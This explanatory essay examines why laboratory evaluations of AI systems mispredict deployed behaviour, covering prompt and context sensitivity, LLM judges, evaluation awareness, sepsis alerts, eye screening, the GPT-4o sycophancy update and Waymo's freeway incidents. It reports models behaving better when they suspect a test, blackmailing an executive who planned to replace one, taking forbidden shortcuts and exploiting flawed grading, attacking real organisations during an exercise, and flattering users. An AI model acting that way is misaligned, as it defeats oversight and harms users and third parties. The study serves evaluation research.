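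On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the 12 prompts under the rigid rules, but only half a point with the language model as judge. The rankings of four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Switching to the judge made little difference for mathematics problems, where the rule-based scoring already recognized equivalent expressions. This supports the explanation that rigid scoring, rather than automatic scoring in general, caused the variation between prompts.

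Hua's team conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artifact of evaluation, which is convincing for average scores but less so for single answers. When people checked a sample of answers by hand, they found that correctness varied across the 12 prompts on 27% of the questions. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. The researchers had set the models to always choose the most probable next word, so random word choice is an unlikely explanation. These changes mostly cancel in the average, as they did for GPT-5-mini, but they cannot cancel for a patient who asks one question and gets one answer.

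The effect also depends on how much the wording changes. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which examines whom models choose to help first, reports no statistically reliable shift in four models after researchers paraphrased 262 prompts, but notes that this doesn't rule out effects from other rewordings. In the experiments on logical reasoning, changing the order of the premises altered the accuracy of OpenAI's models by at most 1.4 points. Completely rewriting the premises lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5, although the right answers stayed the same.

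### What the model is writing

Paraphrasing a question doesn't change the kind of text the model is writing. In practice, the same question can come up in different kinds of text. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the kind of text affects a model's choices, using five models and five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script, and a "neutral" prompt containing only the question.

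Each question offered two options. In the four writing contexts, the researchers added a line before the question naming the kind of text and a line after it instructing the model to reason within that text before choosing. They swapped the order of the options, since models sometimes favour whichever comes first. Altogether, the models made more than 1.2 million choices.

One experiment had five models compare 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes" or "cooler people", and two were matters of fact or close to it, life expectancy and democracy. The team compared each model's choices on each trait between all 10 pairs of contexts, for a total of 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 111 of them, or 37%. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 15. The share was 40% for matters of taste and 31% for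 the other two traits.

To compare the effects of context and noise, the team ran further tests on one model, Llama-3.3-70B. They paraphrased the prompts and varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

| What changed | Significant differences in Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|
| Kind of text | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording of the prompt | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

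The result for temperature is what chance would produce, and the result for wording is not much higher. A tester who checked only temperature and wording would have concluded that the model's preferences were stable. However, the percentages count detectable differences, which may be small. The gap between a model's average rankings of richer and poorer countries changed by 1.9 places out of 15 between contexts on matters of taste, but by only 0.4 on life expectancy and democracy.

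Another experiment measured how much the models value 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death, receiving a million dollars or saving 100 elephants. The researchers used the models' choices to calculate a score for each outcome, with zero for "no change". The ratio of two scores is an exchange rate. For example, if preventing a death scores 6 and saving the elephants scores 2, the model values preventing the death three times as much.

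For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate among the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and the typical difference between any two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Both numbers probably overstate the effect of context somewhat, because noise in the scores would push them above 1 even if context had no effect. Some pairs shifted by factors of more than 30, but these shifts are less meaningful because the ratio becomes very unstable when either outcome's score is near zero.

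The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings, where 1 means an identical order. Saving lives generally came above receiving money, which came above going into debt. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

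One would expect this pattern if a context adds a moderate amount to one side of a sum, which can flip close decisions but not those with a wide margin. If a model prefers saving lives to receiving money in one kind of text, a tester can reasonably expect it to have the same preference in another. The tester has much less reason to expect this consistency when the model values two outcomes about equally.

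The neutral prompt also affected the models' preferences. Relative to their own averages, all five models leaned towards richer countries with the neutral prompt and towards poorer ones in the video script. Earlier researchers had used such bare questions to describe what a model values in general. Trhlik and colleagues argue that the results hold only for the context in which they were measured.

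It is harder to say how much of this sensitivity is unwanted. The models may have changed what they valued or only their guess about what the user expected, and Trhlik's team did not try to separate the two. Judgments about "cooler people" have no right answer, but few people would accept that the value of a life should depend on whether the model is writing an essay or a script. The experiment also didn't test whether the models would act on these choices, which they only stated in hypothetical cases.

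### Caution that disappears from advice

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, studied a behaviour with a clearer standard for what is correct. When two things occur together, an adviser shouldn't conclude that one caused the other without considering alternative explanations. Okumura wrote six scenarios about companies that had adopted AI. In one, employees took 40% less time to write reports after the company adopted AI, but it had improved its procedures at the same time.

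Okumura gave each of four models every scenario in two forms, ten times each. The academic form was a request to examine the data logically "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the practical form was a request for management advice. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another possible cause or the lack of a comparison group. In a separate run of the practical form, after the model gave its advice, Okumura asked it to reconsider that advice from the perspective of causal relationships.

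| Model | Cautious in the academic form | Cautious in the practical form | Cautious after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Almost all of the few cautious answers to requests for practical advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether to introduce AI. In that scenario, 34 of 40 answers were cautious. In the other five scenarios, the user had already settled on a direction and wanted a recommendation or help presenting it, and only 1 of 200 answers was cautious.

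The follow-up results make it unlikely that the models lacked the necessary knowledge. They could name the problems when asked about causes, but rarely did so when asked for a plan. All four would score well on a laboratory test that asks models to look for flaws in causal arguments, yet they would rarely warn a manager who didn't think to ask about them.

The academic form mentions causal relationships and the practical form doesn't, which seriously weakens the experiment as a test of context alone because the task changes along with the setting. A fairer comparison would use the same request in both forms and change only who is asking or why. The scenario with the cautious answers also suggests that the task affected the results, because it too was set in business but asked the model to weigh the evidence. Okumura noticed that difference only after seeing the results, so its effect needs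 to be tested in a new experiment.

The 60 answers per model and form also came from only six scenarios, so they are far from independent. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the answers, including its own. Okumura checked 50 answers without seeing the model's scores and agreed with 90% of those scores, but all 50 were practical advice from Claude Opus 4.7. These limitations are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 80 points, though the gap could be larger or smaller in other fields or with a better-matched pair of prompts.

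### When insensitivity is the fault

Hua's and Okumura's results both depend on language models that judge other models' answers, and these judges have contexts of their own. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as judges of whether a user's request is safe. When a request contained recent slang, the judges received an explanation of the unfamiliar term, an explanation meant for a different request, or no explanation.

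The irrelevant explanations caused no notable drop in the judges' performance, while the relevant ones improved it by about 10% on average. This is how a system should treat context, and it is good evidence against the idea that any irrelevant addition will mislead a language model. Individual verdicts were less steady than the averages. On a multilingual set of requests, adding either kind of explanation left more than 70% of the verdicts unchanged.

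The judges also changed too few verdicts when their rules changed. The researchers gave them new safety rules, for example that any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. These rules should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but only about 5% changed. With the original rules, the judges did about as well as with no rules at all, so they had probably been applying what they learned in training all along.

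When the researchers asked the judges to sort the same requests into categories 1 and 2, without mentioning safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the same new rules. Misunderstanding the rules was therefore not the main problem. The word "safe" apparently led the judges to apply a standard that the instructions could not easily override.

This matters for anyone who sets a different acceptance criterion for each context. A newspaper may allow its assistant to describe violence that a school would not. A judge that applies one fixed standard to both will report false failures at the newspaper and may miss real ones at the school. A low rate of change is therefore not good in itself, and a contrastive experiment needs some context changes that should affect the result as well as some that shouldn't.

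### Larger and newer models

Results are mixed on whether context sensitivity declines as models improve. Among image classifiers, Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks handled changed backgrounds better. Qin's team compared 50 open language models and found that larger ones were less sensitive to changes in the prompt's layout, as were models with extra training in following instructions. Giving a model a few worked examples also reduced this sensitivity. However, the team measured changes in how combinations of words contribute to an answer, not how often the answer changes. The improvements also came mainly from small combinations, which were already fairly stable, while large combinations remained the most changeable.

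Larger models aren't consistently less sensitive to context. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested how the format of a question about an image affects accuracy. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL family, the deviation across formats was 7.1 percentage points for a model with 7 billion weights and 2.6 points for one with 32 billion. In Google's Gemma-3 family, it rose from 3.9 points in the smaller model to 5.9 in the larger. In *Brittlebench* (2026), changes to single words and added context reduced the scores of Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model, about as much as those of open models, although padding around the prompt affected it relatively little.

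In Trhlik's experiments, the most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the most sensitive to context. Its choices differed significantly in 33 of its 60 comparisons between contexts, compared with 15 for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model. One possible reason is that more capable models are better both at ignoring a heading in capital letters, which makes them steadier, and at recognizing what kind of text they are writing, which gives the context more opportunity to influence them. This is a guess, since the experiments covered only five models from four developers. It would explain why more capable models can look steadier in tests of formatting but less steady in tests of the wider context.

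### Contexts that nobody thought of

A controlled experiment can establish that a particular change of context affects a particular system, but not that other changes have no effect, because it covers only the contexts the experimenters thought of. Trhlik's team left out legal, medical and research writing and used only English prompts. They expect most other kinds of text to fall near or between their five contexts, which may be true of tone and audience. But previous researchers had also expected the bare question to be an ordinary baseline, and it was the second most divergent of the five contexts in the experiment on outcomes.

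Changing one thing at a time also misses combinations. If a system's context has ten conditions with two settings each, such as English or Portuguese and morning or night, there are 1,024 possible contexts. An experimenter who starts from one of them and changes each condition separately tests only 11. As the "sick" network showed, a condition that makes no difference in one context can reverse the answer in another.

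These experiments also do not measure how often a system will fail in use. The 37% figure weights every pair of writing contexts equally, however common each context is in use, and it counts changes in behaviour whether or not anyone would object.

Being tested is a part of the model's context that is especially hard to vary in the laboratory. Every prompt in these experiments came from a researcher who wanted to see what the model would do, and a model may be able to tell that it is being tested.

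## Tests that the model recognises as tests

A test is itself a context with its own cues. The people in it may have stock names, and every document the model opens may bear on the same dilemma. Nobody replies to the emails the model sends, and no money moves when it makes a payment. A network can give weight to such cues, as the bank's fraud detector did to capital letters. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition, voiced or internal, that it is probably being tested.

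A model can be aware that it is being evaluated without having the hidden aim of Bostrom's deceptive AI. A learner driver checks the mirrors more often with an examiner in the next seat, usually without planning to stop afterwards. Training may encourage something similar in models. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compared successive training stages of OLMo 3, an open family of models. The models remarked on being tested about equally often after the first two stages but much more often after the last, which rewards the model for answers that a program can check. As one possible explanation, they suggest that models learn to anticipate what evaluators will reward.

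### Why more tests of the same kind don't help

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests, and it recognises 96% of tests. Its failure rate in the laboratory will average 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10%, or 1.36%. With 100 tests, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.2 percentage points, and with 10,000 tests it is about 0.12. The extra tests bring the estimate closer to 1.36%, but in deployment, where the model takes nearly everything to be real, the failure rate is close to 10%.

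Adjusting the bound for the different mix of situations in tests and in actual use, as with the relatives' questions about medicines, helps little here. The model takes 4% of test situations to be real, compared with almost all situations in actual use, so the adjusted bound has to be about 25 times as loose.

A tester could instead look only at the 400 or so tests in 10,000 that the model did not recognise as tests. Their failure rate would be informative if they otherwise resembled real use, but they may well be the most mundane scenarios, with the least incentive to misbehave. The tester also needs a way to tell which tests the model recognised.

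### Asking, reading and probing

The simplest method is to show a model transcripts and ask which come from tests. Leading models do substantially better than chance, according to earlier work that Feng and colleagues review. But this measures whether a model can recognise tests when asked. Because the question raises the possibility of a test, the answer doesn't show whether the model would have thought of it unprompted.

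A model can recognise a test without saying so. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 brought up the possibility of a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both could distinguish tests from real use. Counting only spontaneous remarks would have understated the Opus model's ability to recognise tests.

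Those counts come from a second method, reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Another model usually reads this reasoning and marks any passage that mentions a test. The method misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports an AISI finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. This makes a model's failure to mention a test weaker evidence that it didn't suspect one, though it doesn't show that models have unspoken suspicions.

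A model can also comment more often on being tested for reasons unrelated to awareness. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, made about 30% more such comments than Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, the company attributed this more to extra refusals and a new way of phrasing them than to any large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

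A third method is to look for recognition in the network's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open models 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activity between the two as a probe, a direction along which they could measure how test-like the model's state was. When given a benchmark question and a message from a real user, the probe at the best layer ranked the benchmark question as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

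At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model suspected a test. The probe barely predicted which answers would contain one, as the correlation between the two measures was below 0.19 in every model and layer. Reading the answers and using the probe therefore can't replace each other, and a low rate of suspicion on one measure is poor evidence of a low rate on the other.

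A probe may respond to layout rather than to anything like recognition, because benchmark questions are tidier than what people type. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that much of the apparent awareness in open models was due to format, although the models also had an internal signal that persisted when the prompts were rewritten.

### The figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In one test, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). That test therefore contains almost no examples of how the model behaves when this possibility doesn't occur to it.

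In Anthropic's own automated audit, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is compatible with the 96%, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without letting the idea affect what it does. The two figures also come from different scenarios.

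*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes these numbers and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour. The criticism seems fair, because a judge who connects a suspicion to a choice is interpreting a single transcript, and the score doesn't show what the model would have chosen without the suspicion.

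Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to judge one leading model's alignment because its outputs expressed awareness of being tested so often that the tests were unreliable.

### Does the suspicion change the behaviour?

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive was planning to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers prompted the model to consider first whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

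The gap is large, but it is a correlation. The model's own reasoning, rather than the researchers, determined which group each run fell into. The model may have been more likely to treat the scenario as real when its reasoning was already leading towards blackmail, or some third feature of the reasoning may have influenced both. To support a causal claim, an experimenter would have to change the suspicion, or something that produces it, and keep everything else the same.

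One way to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is to tell it that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a programming task that offered a forbidden shortcut, and compared the original prompt with one that differed only in an added first line, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The result plausibly bears on Mythos 5.2 too, because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains.

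This supports a causal claim about the added line, at least in that task. It is less clear that the line worked by making the model believe it was in a test, since a sentence about measuring behaviour could also have reminded it to behave. peralice calls the work very tentative, ran it over a couple of days, and chose the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier experiments. Across a wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But on an ordinary programming task with flawed grading, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws. Its low cheating rate on the traps may therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves on work that doesn't look like a trap.

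Another way to check whether a model's remarks about being tested affect its behaviour is to edit its written reasoning. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes replacing those remarks with neutral passages and letting the model finish its answer. If the answer changes, the remarks influenced it rather than merely accompanying it. The study's prompts were written to induce awareness, so its results don't indicate how often spontaneous remarks affect behaviour. According to Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other*, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research reported in 2025 that a model's reasoning about being evaluated caused it to take fewer covert actions.

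### Changing the internal sense of being tested

The most direct experiments alter the network's activity. Feng's team looked for neurons in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, that were unusually active or inactive while it wrote sentences about being tested. They then held thousands of these neurons at their average activity in the rest of the model's reasoning. Holding 5,000 of them reduced voiced awareness of being tested from between 12.6% and 51.8% of answers to at most 1.4% in every combination of model and benchmark the team tried.

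The model also refused fewer harmful requests, which would be expected if it had been refusing partly because it identified them as tests. But refusals fell even on questions where it had never mentioned a test. Holding 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate on those questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

Feng and colleagues found that many of the neurons also push directly towards refusal. When they held the same neurons but preserved that push, about half of the lost refusals came back. They divided the total drop as follows:

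| Route from the neurons to fewer refusals | Share of the drop |
|---|---|
| The written remarks about tests disappear | 4–10%, possibly zero |
| The neurons push less towards refusal directly | 48–57% |
| Unspoken awareness weakens, or other internal changes | 39–47% |

The experiment is good evidence that these neurons affect refusals, but weaker evidence that the sense of being tested does. Unspoken awareness accounts for less than half of the drop and might account for none. Earlier studies that shifted a model's activity along a "test" direction have the same problem, because that direction may overlap with the one for refusal. The experiment's figures also come from a single model.

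The direction of the effect also varies. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, shifting a model's activity towards "evaluation" made it comply with harmful requests more often, by 7.5 percentage points, and shifting it towards "deployment" made it safer by the same amount. One reason may be that models can suspect different kinds of test. A model that suspects a safety test has a reason to refuse, while one that suspects a test of ability has a reason to show what it can do. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues for this reason that evaluators should report each kind of suspicion separately instead of one overall rate.

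Gravity7 reports that researchers at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about Gemini. The model did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial, and it acted unethically more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking exercise. A test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is in use. If suspicion improves behaviour in some cases and worsens it in others, an average over all of them could show no effect.

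### Suspicion without consequences, and suspicion that is correct

Some findings give less reason to worry. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which voiced awareness had only a limited effect on behaviour. It also cites work on 25 models, of which only five showed a gap of more than 1% between settings in how often they complied with requests. The small share that Feng's team assigned to the written remarks also supports this view. A model can therefore remark often that it may be in a test and still behave consistently. Anthropic asks Claude for this consistency, in guidelines that permit it to mention that it may be in a test but encourage it to act as if the consequences could be real.

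Many of the remarks models make about being tested are correct. If a model points out that a company's whole correspondence consists of six emails about one scandal, it has identified a fault that the tester can fix. UK AISI extended the standard tool to build a more realistic simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test much less often than with the original tool. To find out how much of the remaining awareness came from the tasks themselves, the institute also used the simulation to run tasks summarised from its staff's real use of Claude. Replaying real past conversations is more realistic still, because the user's words are genuine.

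Models also mistake real situations for tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access. In fact, a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and Claude got into other organisations' systems. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

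Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran that exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Its stated belief therefore predicted its behaviour poorly, and the paper advises evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nobody involved is real.

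Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in this investigation, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or a better ability to recognise evaluations explains the improvement.

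## Evidence from deployed systems

Real patients, passengers and chatbot users seldom supply the artificial cues that let a model distinguish a test from ordinary use. The most direct way to learn whether a system's laboratory results hold in deployment is therefore to compare them with its record there. This comparison is difficult because the two sets of figures often measure different things.

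### Sepsis alerts

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version added up cues from a patient's record using fixed weights, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes, and was not a neural network. Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

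The usual score for a sepsis prediction tool is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its tool. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The tool raised an alert in 18% of the stays, and about one in eight of those alerts was for a patient with sepsis. It still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%.

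In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how sepsis was defined. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was correct on its own definition. The change of definition may therefore account for much of the gap, and we can't tell from these two figures how much the system's move to a new hospital contributed.

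The first version of Epic's sepsis warning tool used antibiotic orders as a cue, but a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. When researchers later gave the tool only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, it did no better than chance (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). A warning is most useful before the doctor has noticed anything, when this cue is missing. Epic's tests combined data from before and after doctors suspected an infection, so the tool could do well on average while failing when a warning was most useful.

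The Epic sepsis model's performance also varies between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, though some of that spread may come from differences in method. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

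Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They ran the first version of the model silently at four US health systems and used the same definition of sepsis at each. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Since the weights were fixed, the spread must come from differences in the patients and in how each hospital tests, treats and keeps records.

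In that study, Wong and Currey's team mainly evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis tool, released in 2022, which combines many small decision trees and can be retrained on a hospital's own past patients. Epic's internal tests at three sites had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. The team followed 227,091 hospital visits after the new version went into use and calculated, for each health system, the alert threshold at which the tool would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

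| Health system | AUC in use | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the developer's tests predicted performance in use quite well. The worst result was 0.01 below Epic's range, and two were above it. One likely reason is that all four health systems had retrained the tool on their own patients, so it was trained in conditions close to those of use. The study can't confirm this, because no site used the tool without retraining it.

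The AUC carried over better than the threshold. It measures only how well the tool ranks patients, while a working alarm also needs a cut-off. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. A hospital could read an accurate report of the tool's AUC elsewhere and still set its alarm badly.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's researchers studied their neural network for detecting diabetic eye disease both in the laboratory and in clinics in Thailand. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the network with human graders on 25,326 stored images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge. Using only gradable images is a sensible way to compare a network with people, but it excludes the unclear images that the network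 will receive in use. The comparison therefore does not show how often a clinic will produce an image that the system cannot read, or what happens to the patient when it does.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. They found that several social and environmental factors affected how well the system performed and how the nurses worked. Google described the study as one of the first of its kind to be published (*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Observation and interviews are good ways to find conditions that nobody thought to include in a test suite, but they are less suited to measuring how much each condition reduces accuracy.

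In a larger study, from December 2018 to March 2020, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues used the system on 7,651 patients in the national programme, with results available during the visit. It was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening eye disease (*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*). A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, describes the system as previously validated, so the network had done well on stored pictures before it did well in primary care.

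Accuracy is a coarse measure, because a system that called every eye healthy would also score highly if few patients had serious disease. Retina specialists also reviewed every image for safety, which an ordinary clinic might not be able to arrange. Still, the system succeeded in the field, and this doesn't conflict with what Beede's team saw. A network can read the images it receives very well even though lighting, equipment or staff workload determines which ones reach it.

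### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Four days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives an unusually full account of the checks it had made:

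- The offline evaluations, which are test suites for skills such as mathematics and coding and for chat performance and personality, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving a new one to a small number of real users, people seemed to like the update.
- The safety evaluations that could block a release looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users.
- Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

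None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. OpenAI chose the good scores over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test is the most instructive of these failures. It used real users' requests, so neither artificial scenarios nor a laboratory mix of topics can explain why it missed the problem. It mainly measured whether users approved of the answers, and flattery tends to raise approval. A larger test of the same kind would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the update. The expert testers came closer to finding the fault, although they had no numbers and far fewer conversations.

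OpenAI's early explanation for the sycophancy is that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including one that rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check, an effect that testing them one at a time could not reveal.

Context explains part of what happened. OpenAI says it was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Praising someone's plan to stop taking their medicine could do far more harm than praising a weak poem. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time", and short tests would miss a problem that builds up over weeks.

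But the updated model probably also flattered people in the kinds of conversation that OpenAI did test, in which case scoring those conversations for sycophancy would have revealed it. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a test was missing than that the model's behaviour depended on context. OpenAI had a written standard for sycophancy but didn't check the update against it. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process.

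### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the largest field record of the systems discussed here. Waymo reports that across 271 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026)). These figures imply that its cars were in about 185 injury crashes, while human drivers would have been in about 1,026. That is plenty of data to estimate an injury rate, but not enough to estimate a death rate with much precision.

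Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, calls Waymo's results promising but warns that they depend on a method of comparison the company chose. An independent study covering roughly 50 million miles also favored Waymo, finding 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Even so, errors in method would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

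Waymo tests its cars on closed courses and then in phases on public roads before it expands its service (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* reports that the company opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. Starting five months later, its cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes.

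Waymo reported in a filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones six times on 11 and 19 April 2026 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update. The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

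Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Giving too much priority to hazards resembles the triage service's error of giving too much weight to a friend's remark. Avoiding hazards is normally right, but when a lane is closed it can lead a car somewhere worse. The filing doesn't establish whether a neural network or some other part of the software set that priority, so this is an analogy rather than a finding about weak cues.

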